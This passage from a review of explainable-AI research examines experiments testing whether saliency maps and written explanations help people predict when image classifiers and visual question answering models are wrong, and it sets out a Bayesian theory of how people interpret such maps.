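where $H$ is the share of errors that people predict, $F$ is the share of correct answers that they mistake for errors, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A value of zero means no discrimination. Calculated from the average probabilities, maps raised $d'$ from 1.33 to 1.46 for ordinary errors and from 1.27 to 1.58 for adversarial ones. So this measure shows a small gain where the log-odds show almost none, and the choice between them depends on assumptions about how people decide that the experiment didn't test.

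Yang and colleagues' larger experiment shows even less sign that maps help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Across all conditions, maps raised the log-odds of expecting an error by 0.43 when the network was wrong and by 0.56 when it was right. Sensitivity ($d'$) was 0.65 in the group that saw maps and helpful examples and 0.60 in the control group. Overall scores rose mainly because people came to expect more errors, and the network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, far more than people expected at first.

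Confusion could produce a similar pattern, since a person who guesses at random will predict half the errors and half the correct answers. But it can't explain the size of the effects. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the share of errors that participants predicted rose from 32.5% to 44.0%. If guessing had caused that rise, the share of correct answers predicted would have fallen to about 62%, but it fell only to 78.9%. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, guessing would have lowered the share of correct answers predicted to about 63%, but it was still 95% with maps.

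The main effect is therefore to make people doubt the network's predictions, perhaps while helping them slightly to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Neither experiment had a control group that saw no maps but was told that the network was wrong about two thirds of these photographs. Such a group would have been useful because, in Yang and colleagues' experiment, anyone in it who recognised the objects could have scored 67% by always choosing the false label. That is 12 points more than people scored with maps and helpful examples.

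Doubt can still be valuable when people trust a classifier too much, because a map that makes them stop and think may prevent some accidents. But a sentence about the classifier's error rate is much easier to produce than a map, and it doesn't make people think they understand how the classifier works.

### When people already know that the model is wrong

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were chosen at random from ImageNet's remaining labels. Because workers already knew the algorithm was wrong, doubting it more could not help them answer. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the photograph. One was made with Grad-CAM,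 one with SmoothGrad, and three blacked out everything except the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image.

The maps made people's guesses less accurate. In the first experiment, 81% of guesses were right without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs and mostly the same workers, so Shen and Huang repeated the test with 200 new photographs, showing the same ones in both conditions to separate groups of workers. Accuracy was lower this time, and the maps again reduced it, from 73% to 63%.

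The researchers also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the error:

| Probable cause of the error | First experiment, without maps → with maps | Second experiment, without maps → with maps | Photographs in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 76% → 77% | 52% → 57% | 44 |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 77% → 83% | 71% → 74% | 20 |
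| The two categories look alike | 87% → 71% | 84% → 66% | 112 |
| It relied on the background or context | 75% → 54% | 59% → 41% | 18 |
| ImageNet's own label was wrong | 78% → 71% | 77% → 67% | 6 |

The losses on look-alike categories and on background errors were significant in both experiments. The small gains in the first two rows were not.

The look-alikes were easy to identify without maps. If the photograph shows one kind of dog and the options are another kind of dog and four random things, a person can find the answer without knowing anything about neural networks. Maps had little to add and may have drawn attention away from the obvious resemblance. Five maps on one page are also a lot to look at, and Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps may have interfered with each other. They also suggest that the mapping methods work poorly on images that the classifier gets wrong.

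This result is compatible with the improvements that Folke and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. When there are only two labels, a person who suspects an error already knows which one to choose. Shen and Huang's workers had to work out what the network had mistaken the object for, and the maps did not help them do that. Their experiments can't show whether maps help people notice an error, because the workers already knew there was one.

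### Accepting wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to notice errors, and they mostly failed. For each of ten photographs, 50 participants saw one heatmap for the network's prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Five of the ten predictions were wrong. The researchers withheld the predicted label so that participants had to judge from the heatmap rather than from their own knowledge.

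Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of ImageNet photographs accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. For photographs of birds, where a network had to identify the species, the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%. The five-point gap for birds gives people very little basis for deciding whether to trust a network.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust wrong predictions. Their experiment can't establish that, because it had no group without explanations. It shows how often people accept wrong predictions when they have maps, but not whether they would accept fewer without them. Kim and colleagues say they didn't include such a group because participants would have had no relevant information without the label or the map.

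Folke and colleagues' participants expected ResNet-50 to be right in about 56% of the cases where it made ordinary errors when they saw maps, compared with about 73% when they didn't. The figure with maps is nearly the same as the 55% here, for the same type of network and photograph. Maps can therefore help people catch errors even if people who see them still believe most errors. The results differ more for correct predictions, of which participants recognised 95% in Folke and colleagues' task and 71% in this one. People who can see the labels already know a good deal about whether the network is likely to be right, and the heatmap alone is a poor replacement for that knowledge.

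In a harder task, participants saw four unlabelled heatmaps of the same photograph, each computed for a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants chose the right map 71.2% of the time for birds that the network had identified correctly, but only 26.4% of the time for birds it had misidentified. When asked instead which class the network had predicted, they were right for 53.6% of the misidentified birds. The four maps shared one colour scale, so the map for the predicted class may simply have looked brightest. People could often tell which class the network had predicted, but not whether the prediction was correct.

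Showing people three example photographs from the predicted class helped a little, mostly when the prediction was correct, as Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. For birds, people accepted 83.2% of correct predictions with the examples, up from 72.4% without them, and rejected 36.8% of wrong ones, up from 32.8%.

### Errors from looking in an odd place

Folke and colleagues suggest that maps help when a classifier relies on strange features, as it tends to with adversarial images. Extending this idea would reconcile the conflicting results. People could use a map to spot an error when the highlighting falls somewhere odd, such as the rails beneath a train, but not when the predicted and correct categories depend on the same part of the image. Maps for "Yorkshire terrier" and "silky terrier", for example, would both highlight the dog.

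Saliency maps helped significantly more with adversarial errors than with ordinary ones. In Shen and Huang's experiments, people did worse with maps when the categories looked alike. When the network had labelled another object, people with maps did slightly better in both experiments, but not significantly.

Saliency maps should help most with background errors, yet in both experiments they lowered accuracy by about 20 points. In Shen and Huang's example, a network responds to a bathroom by predicting "shower curtain", although there is no curtain. Highlighting on the bathroom can show a viewer that something is wrong, but this doesn't help people who already know that and have to name the wrong prediction. The result is also weak because the second experiment included only 18 such photographs. It counts against the idea that highlighting in an odd location reveals what the network predicted,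 but leaves open whether it reveals that the prediction was wrong.

The supplementary material for *HIVE* gives more direct evidence, reporting where the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The point lay inside a box drawn around the object in 95% of the photographs ResNet-50 classified correctly and, using the map for the wrong label, in 82% of those it misclassified. The point was therefore outside the box more often when the model was wrong, as the proposal requires, but it was inside the box for most errors.

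Suppose a person expects an error whenever the map's brightest point falls outside the object. Of 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50 gets 239 wrong. The person would catch about 43 of these errors but would also reject about 38 of the 761 correct answers, making about five more correct judgements than by always trusting the network. A measure of where the highlighting fell added similarly little to the program in Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays.

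Kim and colleagues' participants do not seem to have followed the rule, because their confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap covered the object. Location mattered somewhat in the study by Kares and colleagues, where people knew what the object was. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people estimated the network's accuracy on a category better when more of the highlighting lay on the object. That analysis covered only 12 categories and concerned estimates for a whole category rather than single errors.

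However, a box around the object is a crude standard. If the box around the barn includes its roof, it also includes the weathervane, so a map that is brightest there would count as highlighting the right place. People can see that a weathervane is an odd way to recognise a barn. To test whether this helps them, a study would have to sort errors by how strange the highlighted feature looks to a person, and include correct answers based on equally strange features. In the imaginary collection of train photographs, for example, the classifier relies on the rails both when it correctly identifies a train and when it mistakes an empty track for one.

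## A formal theory of how people read saliency maps

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns the idea that people notice odd highlighting into a formula. For each photograph, the formula predicts how strongly people will expect the model to choose each label after seeing the map.

In the theory, people start by expecting the network to choose the label they would choose themselves. Yang and colleagues had measured this belief projection a year earlier. People then compare the saliency map with the map they would draw to justify each label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose drawing it resembles more. For the barn that a network classified as a flagpole, most people would draw around the walls and roof to justify "barn", and around something tall and thin to justify "flagpole". A map that is brightest on the weathervane looks more like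 the second drawing.

Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

$$P(c \mid \text{map}, \text{image}) = \frac{L_c\,P_c}{\sum_k L_k\,P_k}$$

The left side is how strongly a person who has seen both the image and the map expects the network to have chosen label $c$. The prior, $P_c$, is how strongly the person expected that label from the image alone. The likelihood, $L_c$, is how readily the person would have given this map as the reason for that label. The sum runs over all available labels $k$, which makes the final beliefs add up to 1.

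The likelihood depends on $s_c$, the similarity between the saliency map and the person's own drawing for label $c$:

$$L_c = \lambda \exp[-\lambda(1 - s_c)]$$

A perfect match has a similarity of 1. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the match gets worse, and it is the only number the researchers fitted to their data. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

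For the similarity itself, the theory uses cosine similarity:

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

where $e_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the saliency map and $d_i$ is its brightness in the drawing for label $c$. If an image had only four pixels, and the map highlighted the first two while the drawing covered the second and third, the similarity would be $1/(\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2})$, or 0.5.

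### Two worked cases

In a hypothetical example, a person thinks there is a 90% chance that the network will label a barn correctly and a 10% chance that it will answer "flagpole", and $\lambda$ is 5.

In the first case, the network outputs "flagpole". The map has a similarity of 0.7 to the person's flagpole drawing and 0.3 to their barn drawing. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives $0.10 \times 5e^{-1.5} = 0.112$ for "flagpole" and $0.90 \times 5e^{-3.5} = 0.136$ for "barn". "Flagpole" makes up 45% of the total, so the map raises the chance of a correct prediction from 10% to 45%.

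In the second case, the network answered "barn", but for an odd reason. The map's similarity is 0.6 to the flagpole drawing and 0.5 to the barn drawing, which gives 0.068 for "flagpole" and 0.369 for "barn". The chance of a correct prediction falls from 90% to 84.5%.

With two labels, the formula reduces to a shift in log-odds. If $w$ is the wrong label and $t$ the true one,

$$\ln\frac{P(w \mid \text{map}, \text{image})}{P(t \mid \text{map}, \text{image})} = \ln\frac{P_w}{P_t} + \lambda\,(s_w - s_t)$$

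A map that fits the wrong label better therefore helps when the network is wrong and harms when the network is right. A map that fits the true label better does the reverse, but it can help only a little because the prediction is already likely to be correct. If the second barn's map had matched the barn drawing by 0.7 and the flagpole drawing by 0.3, the chance of a correct prediction would have risen only from 90% to 98.5%.

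According to the formula, people can use maps to tell errors from correct answers only if the maps look odder, on average, when the network is wrong. If the correctly labelled barn had come with a map as odd as the first one, the chance of a correct prediction would have fallen from 90% to 55%, a loss as large as the gain on the error. The three researchers expected that maps would generally look odder for errors, but acknowledged that a network sometimes relies on strange features and still gets the answer right.

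Chapagai and colleagues found no consistent difference of this kind in chest X-rays. But their study only partly tests the assumption, because a map can highlight only the chest and still fit a different diagnosis from the one the network gave.

### How well the theory predicts people's answers

The researchers tested the theory with the same two-label task and mixture of 89 photographs as Folke and colleagues. ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of the photographs correctly. The 41 people in the control condition saw no maps, and the researchers used their answers to set the prior for each photograph. Another 46 people saw a saliency map on each photograph for the label the network had chosen.

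Other participants supplied the drawings. Sixty-five enclosed the object that the true label named, and 72 enclosed the regions they believed a robot had attended to when it chose the other label. The researchers averaged the drawings for each label. Only the second group had to guess about a machine, so the two sets of drawings don't measure quite the same thing. The first group originally had 160 people, but the researchers dropped 95 whose drawings differed too much from everyone else's. Their preregistered rule would have excluded 82%. The results were similar under both rules, but either way the drawings represent a consensus rather than what any one person would draw.

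| | No maps | With maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Network right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The percentages are the share of people who predicted the network's label. The theory reproduces the pattern without using information about whether the network was right. However, the three-point loss on correct answers has a standard error of about four points (calculated from the published standard errors), so this experiment alone can't show that maps did any harm there. Results also varied a lot between photographs, and people did worse with maps on 33 of the 89.

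The theory's predictions for the 89 photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual success, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. A high correlation is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the theory starts from real people's answers about the same photographs. A better test is to change one component of the theory and see whether its predictions get worse. For each comparison, the researchers repeatedly fitted $\lambda$ to 88 photographs and predicted the answers for the one left out.

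| Change to the theory | Increase in mean squared error (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ignore the map and keep the prior | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) |
| Replace cosine similarity with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) |
| Replace the exponential decay with a symmetrical Beta curve | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

All three changes made the predictions significantly worse, but the alternatives were fairly weak. The Beta curve gives a perfect match no more weight than a complete mismatch, and few people would read a map that way. A straight line that falls as the match gets worse would have been a stronger alternative. No version tested the prior by assuming that people start at 50% for each label.

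The published averages allow a rough check on the first comparison. Maps changed the success rate by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a prediction that ignores them has a mean squared error of about 0.035. The full theory reduces that error by 0.014. A much simpler rule, that any map makes people ten points more likely to expect the wrong label, would reduce it by about 0.011, so much of the theory's improvement could come from general doubt. But the simpler rule would also predict a ten-point loss on correct answers, where people lost only three, so comparing the map with the drawings probably contributes something. The experiment is still weaker evidence for that comparison than the correlation of 0.86 suggests.

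*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, a 2024 study of explanations for language models, provides some support for the comparison. It describes an "explanation confirmation bias", in which people judge a saliency map by whether it marks the words they would have marked. As the theory predicts, maps made by humans helped participants more than maps made by a machine, but participants did even better with no explanation.

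### Cases the theory does not cover

When people would make the same drawing for two labels, as is roughly true of Yorkshire terrier and silky terrier, $s_w$ equals $s_t$ and the map should have no effect. But in Shen and Huang's experiments, maps made people worse at naming the network's label when the categories looked alike. The maps may have distracted people, an effect the formula doesn't include.

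*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the maps, which usually don't specify what the label is being compared with. Highlighted fur may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". A contrastive map, which shows what favours one label over a named alternative, could distinguish the two terriers, but it would only help people who know how the breeds differ.

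The similarity measure favours larger objects when a map is very diffuse. A map that is bright almost everywhere has a similarity of about 0.71 to a drawing that covers half the image and 0.32 to one that covers a tenth. With $\lambda$ at 5, this difference would multiply the odds in favour of the larger object by about seven, although the map contains almost no information. People may instead ignore such a map.

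The formula also requires a list of labels and a drawing for each. This is manageable with two labels, but a person who must name the network's answer without a list has to think of a label such as "shower curtain" before comparing the map with anything. The researchers acknowledge that collecting human drawings limits how widely they can apply the theory, and suggest generating approximations of them automatically.

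Experts would have different priors and make different drawings. An engineer who has seen many classifiers rely on backgrounds might draw the rails to justify "train", and so find nothing odd in a map that highlights them. The theory predicts that radiologists, however, would doubt many correct answers from the convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study if they compared its Grad-CAM maps with their own markings. When the network correctly reported an abnormality at Stanford Hospital, the brightest point of the map still missed the abnormality 31% of the time.

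The theory also leaves out learning, which is a larger omission. It treats every photograph as if it were the first, and the participants received no feedback. But in the line-plot experiment for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people had no initial reason to expect the AI to rely on one stretch of the line over another, and had to learn from feedback.

Newer models of how people interpret explanations include this kind of learning. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) modelled how 335 people predicted an AI's output from five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. The simulated person stores earlier cases, recalls those that resemble the new one, and gradually forgets older ones. *Rules or Weights?*, another 2026 paper, describes a model that updates its estimate of each factor's influence after every trial with feedback.

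The *CoAX* experiment also suggests that people don't all read an explanation in the same way. Some participants saw bars that showed how much each attribute mattered but not the direction of its influence, as in an ordinary saliency map. Of their sessions, 37% to 39% fitted a strategy of working out each direction and adding up the bars, and another 22% to 35% fitted a strategy of ignoring the bars. When the bars also showed direction, everyone whose answers were better than random fitted the adding-up strategy. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that saliency methods may be harder to interpret when they discard negative values.

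Their model assigned higher probabilities to people's actual choices than three machine-learning alternatives did, but when the comparison penalised additional parameters, a small neural network did better for the bars that showed direction. *CoAX* does not test the 2022 formula either, because it covers tables rather than photographs. To apply the *CoAX* model to saliency maps, the researchers would have to add a step that recognises the highlighted objects or parts.

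### When an explanation can reveal an error

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, ask what people can learn about a model's errors from an explanation. They distinguish the function that gives the true label, $f(X)$, from the model's function, $g(X)$. The model makes an error when the two differ. A saliency map comes from $g$ alone, so it contains no independent information about the true label.

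Whether a saliency map helps people detect errors depends on what they know and see. If they can recognise a barn and the screen shows the network's answer, "flagpole", the error is obvious and a map adds nothing. If the screen hides the answer, as in the 2022 experiment, a map can help them work it out and compare it with the truth. It is harder when people see the network's answer but don't know the truth, as with a hotel review that may be fake. Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation then can't help people detect errors unless they already have some intuition about the task. For example, someone without the expertise to diagnose pneumonia may still know that a watermark in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

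Their example of a reader without intuitions is an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If the map highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of letters with sport, but not whether that association is correct. The 2022 formula doesn't account for even this much learning, because the alien would have no drawings to compare with the map.

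The proof assumes that the model's answer already makes the best use of everything the model has computed. Actual maps can break this assumption by showing uncertainty that the label alone does not. When the convolutional network in the X-ray study reported no abnormality, concentrated highlighting suggested that it had narrowly missed one. At the Vietnamese hospitals, a program using only this sign would rank a missed abnormality as more suspicious than a correct negative 78% of the time. A reader could use the sign without medical intuition, but the network's confidence already contained the same warning.

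Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an AI's prediction and which of the two attributes had influenced it more. When the researchers renamed the attributes "A" and "B", which removed most of people's intuitions about them, participants agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% when they saw the real names.

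The clearest comparison involves the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the AI made the prediction they would probably have made themselves, they accepted it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their expectations, they accepted it only 22% to 25% of the time. The explanation therefore affected acceptance, but far less than whether the prediction matched their expectations. The researchers don't present the experiment as a direct test of their theorems, because the AI and its explanations were artificial and they measured whether people agreed with the AI rather than whether they found its errors.

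Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. Such a person could get the same information from the input. Any benefit must therefore come from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss. An experimenter can estimate in advance how much an explanation could at most improve people's decisions by comparing their unaided decisions with the best decisions the input allows.

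Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments with text. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help, and heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, so the highlighting may have helped mainly by making people read more carefully. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, they already used most of the available information, and no explanation changed their accuracy by more than about two points.

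Even a perfect reader can't recover information that a map lacks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose values must add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. For example, a model could have one input, the visibility of the rails, and a score that rises steadily from 0 with no rails to 0.8 with fully visible ones. A second model's score could rise from 0 to 1.0 at half visibility, then fall to 0.8 at full visibility. With no rails as the baseline, these methods give fully visible rails a value of 0.8 in both models, but making the rails slightly fainter would lower the first model's score and raise the second's.

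Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, nobody can rely on such values to do better than random guessing on questions of this kind, including whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't cover the masking method in the 2022 experiment. Rather than which label the network gave, it concerns what would happen if the image changed. To find that out, the researchers recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary.

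## Predicting whether a visual question answering model will be right

Three groups of researchers have asked people to predict whether a visual question answering (VQA) model would be right. In 2018, one group found a large benefit from explanations and another found none. In 2020, the third found a significant benefit only when the model was wrong. Participants saw very different things on the screen, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

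### Maps combined with sentences

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a model that answers a question about an image, then highlights a region and writes a sentence to justify the answer. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about one picture, the model answered "no", highlighted a hot dog, and mentioned it and its toppings in the sentence. Another version named the activity in a photograph, such as mowing a lawn. The researchers trained both versions on explanations that people had written for two new datasets, VQA-X for questions and ACT-X for activities.

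In the experiment, people saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. They guessed whether the model had been right. The model was right in half of the cases, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, VQA-X | Correct guesses, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Sentence only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Map and sentence, trained on general descriptions of images | 66.5% | 72.5% |
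| Map and sentence, trained on explanations | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Seeing the full explanation, a map and a sentence, made people's predictions more accurate by 12.5 percentage points on VQA-X and 29 points on ACT-X. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the map, because no group saw a map without a sentence. The closest comparison is with people who saw explanations from the sentence-only version, whose accuracy was 8.5 points lower on VQA-X and 4 points lower on ACT-X. But that version also wrote worse sentences. In a separate test on ACT-X, judges rated 21% of its sentences at least as good as a human's, compared with 38% for the full model. Better sentences could account for some or all of the difference in people's accuracy.

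Park and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the number of participants for this experiment. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 judgements per condition. If there were 200 and they were independent, the gains over no explanation are too large to be due to chance, but the gains over the sentence alone could be.

Showing people the correct answer probably made the task much easier. The model writes its sentence to justify its own answer, so a sentence that doesn't fit the correct answer reveals an error. For example, if the correct answer is "no, this is not a healthy meal" and the sentence mentions a variety of vegetables, the model must have answered "yes". In one of the paper's examples, the model mistakes another activity for vacuuming and justifies that answer, so anyone who knows the real activity can see that the sentence doesn't fit. This explanation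 is inferred from the study's design, and the researchers did not test it. It would explain why the sentence alone raised people's accuracy from near chance to 76.5% on ACT-X.

If people did it that way, the explanation mostly helped them work out the model's answer, which the researchers had hidden. Showing them that answer would have worked better, because they could have compared it with the correct one.

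The model computes one attention map to answer the question and a second one afterwards to guide the sentence, and it presents the second as its explanation. On ACT-X, the second map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the regions that people marked as evidence, compared with 0.01 for the first. People who saw the second map may therefore have learned little about how the model reached its answer.

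### Maps without sentences

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested maps without sentences and found no benefit. They recruited 280 online workers and gave each one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. The first 50 images were for practice and the other 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give. Neither group saw the model's answer before responding.

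The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: the model's attention map, a Grad-CAM map for the model's most confident answer, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the names of those answers.

Practice with feedback helped a great deal:

| | Correctness prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% (always expect a right answer) | 31.4% (always choose the model's most common answer to that question) |
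| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback during practice | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Explanations made no significant difference to either task, whether workers had feedback and saw them throughout, had feedback and saw explanations only during practice, or had no feedback and saw explanations only during the test.

Workers learned from feedback about patterns that run across many images. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time, and counted badly. A map of one image doesn't show any of these patterns. One worker who had seen explanations remarked that the model could look at the right spot and still get the answer wrong. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

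The researchers also trained programs to predict the model's errors, which gives a rough idea of how much information the explanations contained. A program that used the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time. With only the top five confidences, the ones shown in the bar chart, accuracy fell to 61.4%. So the bar chart probably contained little information that could help people predict the model's errors.

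The Grad-CAM maps look more informative. A program given the question and the map predicted correctly 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. But the programs learned from far more examples than any worker saw, and workers who had practised with feedback reached 75.8% without a map. The maps may have contained useful information that people couldn't extract, or that they had already learned through practice.

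This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers divided the 280 workers among at least ten conditions, or at most 28 per condition on average. They could easily have missed a gain of five or six points, like the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found for image classification.

The scores also combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The model answered 58.3% of the questions in the correctness task correctly. Suppose maps helped people predict 10 more of every 100 errors but made them wrongly doubt 7 more of every 100 correct answers. The gain would be $0.417 \times 10 = 4.2$ points and the loss $0.583 \times 7 = 4.1$ points, so the overall score would hardly change.

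### Right and wrong answers reported separately

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) did separate the two. Ninety people predicted whether a VQA model would answer questions correctly. The researchers left out yes/no and counting questions to avoid trivial cases. Participants made each prediction without seeing the model's answer. They then saw the correct answer and the model's five most likely answers with their probabilities, so everyone had feedback throughout.

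The six groups had 15 people each. The control group saw only the image and the question. A second group also saw the model's attention map, and a third could redraw that map and see how the answer changed. A fourth saw a map that highlighted whole objects. A fifth saw boxes around the objects that received the most attention, a diagram of how those objects were related, and a written description. The last group saw every kind of explanation. The five explanation groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without.

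Every explanation group predicted whether the model would be right more accurately overall than the control group. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Folke and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classification, where maps mainly helped people predict errors.

However, finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect doesn't prove that the two differ, and Alipour and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference. Their tests also compare all the groups at once, so they don't establish that the attention map alone helps. The 10,513 trials came from only 90 people, so if the tests treated every trial as independent, the result is less certain than the p-values imply.

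General doubt about the model is a less convincing explanation here than in the classification experiments, because feedback after every trial showed people in the control group how often the model failed.

The time spent on each trial is another possible explanation. Each session lasted up to an hour, and participants completed as many trials as they could. The control group averaged 275 trials, the group that saw the attention map 122, and the group that saw everything 56. If they all used the full hour, the control group spent about 13 seconds on each trial and the attention map group about 30. Some of that extra time went on rating the explanations, but people who look at a picture for longer may also notice more of what makes a question hard. But the control group also had far more practice, which should have helped it. A control group that spent the same time on each image without a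 map would have helped to settle this.

Some of the explanations also described the picture more than the model. The boxes, object labels and written descriptions came from human annotations, and the model's attention only determined which of them appeared. The object map used a different image-processing network from the one that produced the answers.

Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before predicting whether the model would be right. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate predictions when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the explanations people found most helpful became more misleading when the model failed. Perhaps people call an explanation helpful when it convinces them that the model will succeed, which leads them to the correct prediction only if it does. Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory suggests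 that maps would have this effect if they match what people would have drawn themselves.

The group that saw all the explanations did no better than the others, and in interviews some participants said that there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident in their first predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. This is discouraging because redrawing a map and running the model again seems close to the experiment that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. However, redrawing the map changes only the weight that the model gives to parts of the image, and the model also relies on the question's wording, which participants couldn't alter.

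### Ranking what the model is good at

People who can't predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly may still know that it names colours well and counts badly. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of knowledge in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*. Participants saw 25 blocks of four questions. Each block had one question about an action, one about an object, one about an attribute such as colour, and one that required counting. After each block, participants ranked the four types of question by how well the model had done. The researchers compared these rankings with the model's accuracy on each type.

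They tested two models, each with two groups of ten people. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and their probabilities, and one group for each model saw an attention map first.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actions | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy on attributes | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy on objects | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy on counting | 45.8% | 60.1% |
| Final rank correlation without maps | 0.757 | 0.611 |
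| Final rank correlation with maps | 0.805 | 0.921 |

For the older model, the improvement with maps was small and not significant (p = 0.07). For the newer model, it was large and highly significant. The researchers attribute the difference to better maps, since the newer model used information about whole objects and its attention covered the relevant objects more evenly.

The newer model's result may be less impressive than it looks. The model's accuracy on actions and attributes differed by less than two points, so someone who swapped only those two in the ranking would understand the model almost perfectly but have a correlation of 0.8 instead of 1. The control group, which saw no maps, also did worse on this model than the control group for the older one, which left more room for improvement. With ten people in each group, a few participants could have caused much of that difference.

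The task is also easier than predicting a single answer, because participants could watch the model succeed and fail. Maps may have helped them interpret what they had already seen. Knowing that a model counts badly is useful, but it isn't enough to predict which crowds the model will miscount.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways that affect what an explanation could contribute:

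| Experiment | Wrong answers in the test | Feedback | Explanation | Answer visible before the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 50% | None reported | Map with a sentence | Only the correct answer |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, correctness prediction | About 42% | During practice, for some groups | Map or confidence bars | Neither answer |
| Alipour and colleagues, correctness prediction | Varied with a random choice of questions | After every trial | Map, other explanations, or all of them | Neither answer |
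| Alipour and colleagues, ranking | Varied at random between blocks | Model's answers after every question | Map | The model's answers |

The large benefit in the first experiment is weak evidence that saliency maps help, because it probably depends on the sentence and the visible correct answer. Neither of the next two experiments included both.

Feedback is unlikely to explain why explanations helped in the third experiment but not the second, because the second included groups with and without feedback, and explanations helped neither. The choice of questions may matter more. A worker who sees the same question 100 times can learn how the model tends to answer it, and then has little use for a map. That is harder when the question changes every time, so clues in the individual image become more useful. No experiment has varied only the choice of questions.

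The null result could be compatible with the mixed one if opposite effects on right and wrong answers cancelled out in the second experiment.

### Answers from newer models

The models in these experiments chose from a fixed list of answers. Current vision-language models write their own answers and can justify them in words, so recent experiments often test written reasons rather than maps. Whether an explanation helps still depends on whether the model is right. Written reasons tend to make people more likely to accept the model's answer, which helps when it is right, whereas saliency maps in the classification experiments made people more doubtful, which helped when the network was wrong.

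The clearest evidence with human participants comes from language models that answer questions without images. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources worked better. They increased reliance on correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself, evidently because the contradiction helped them notice the error.

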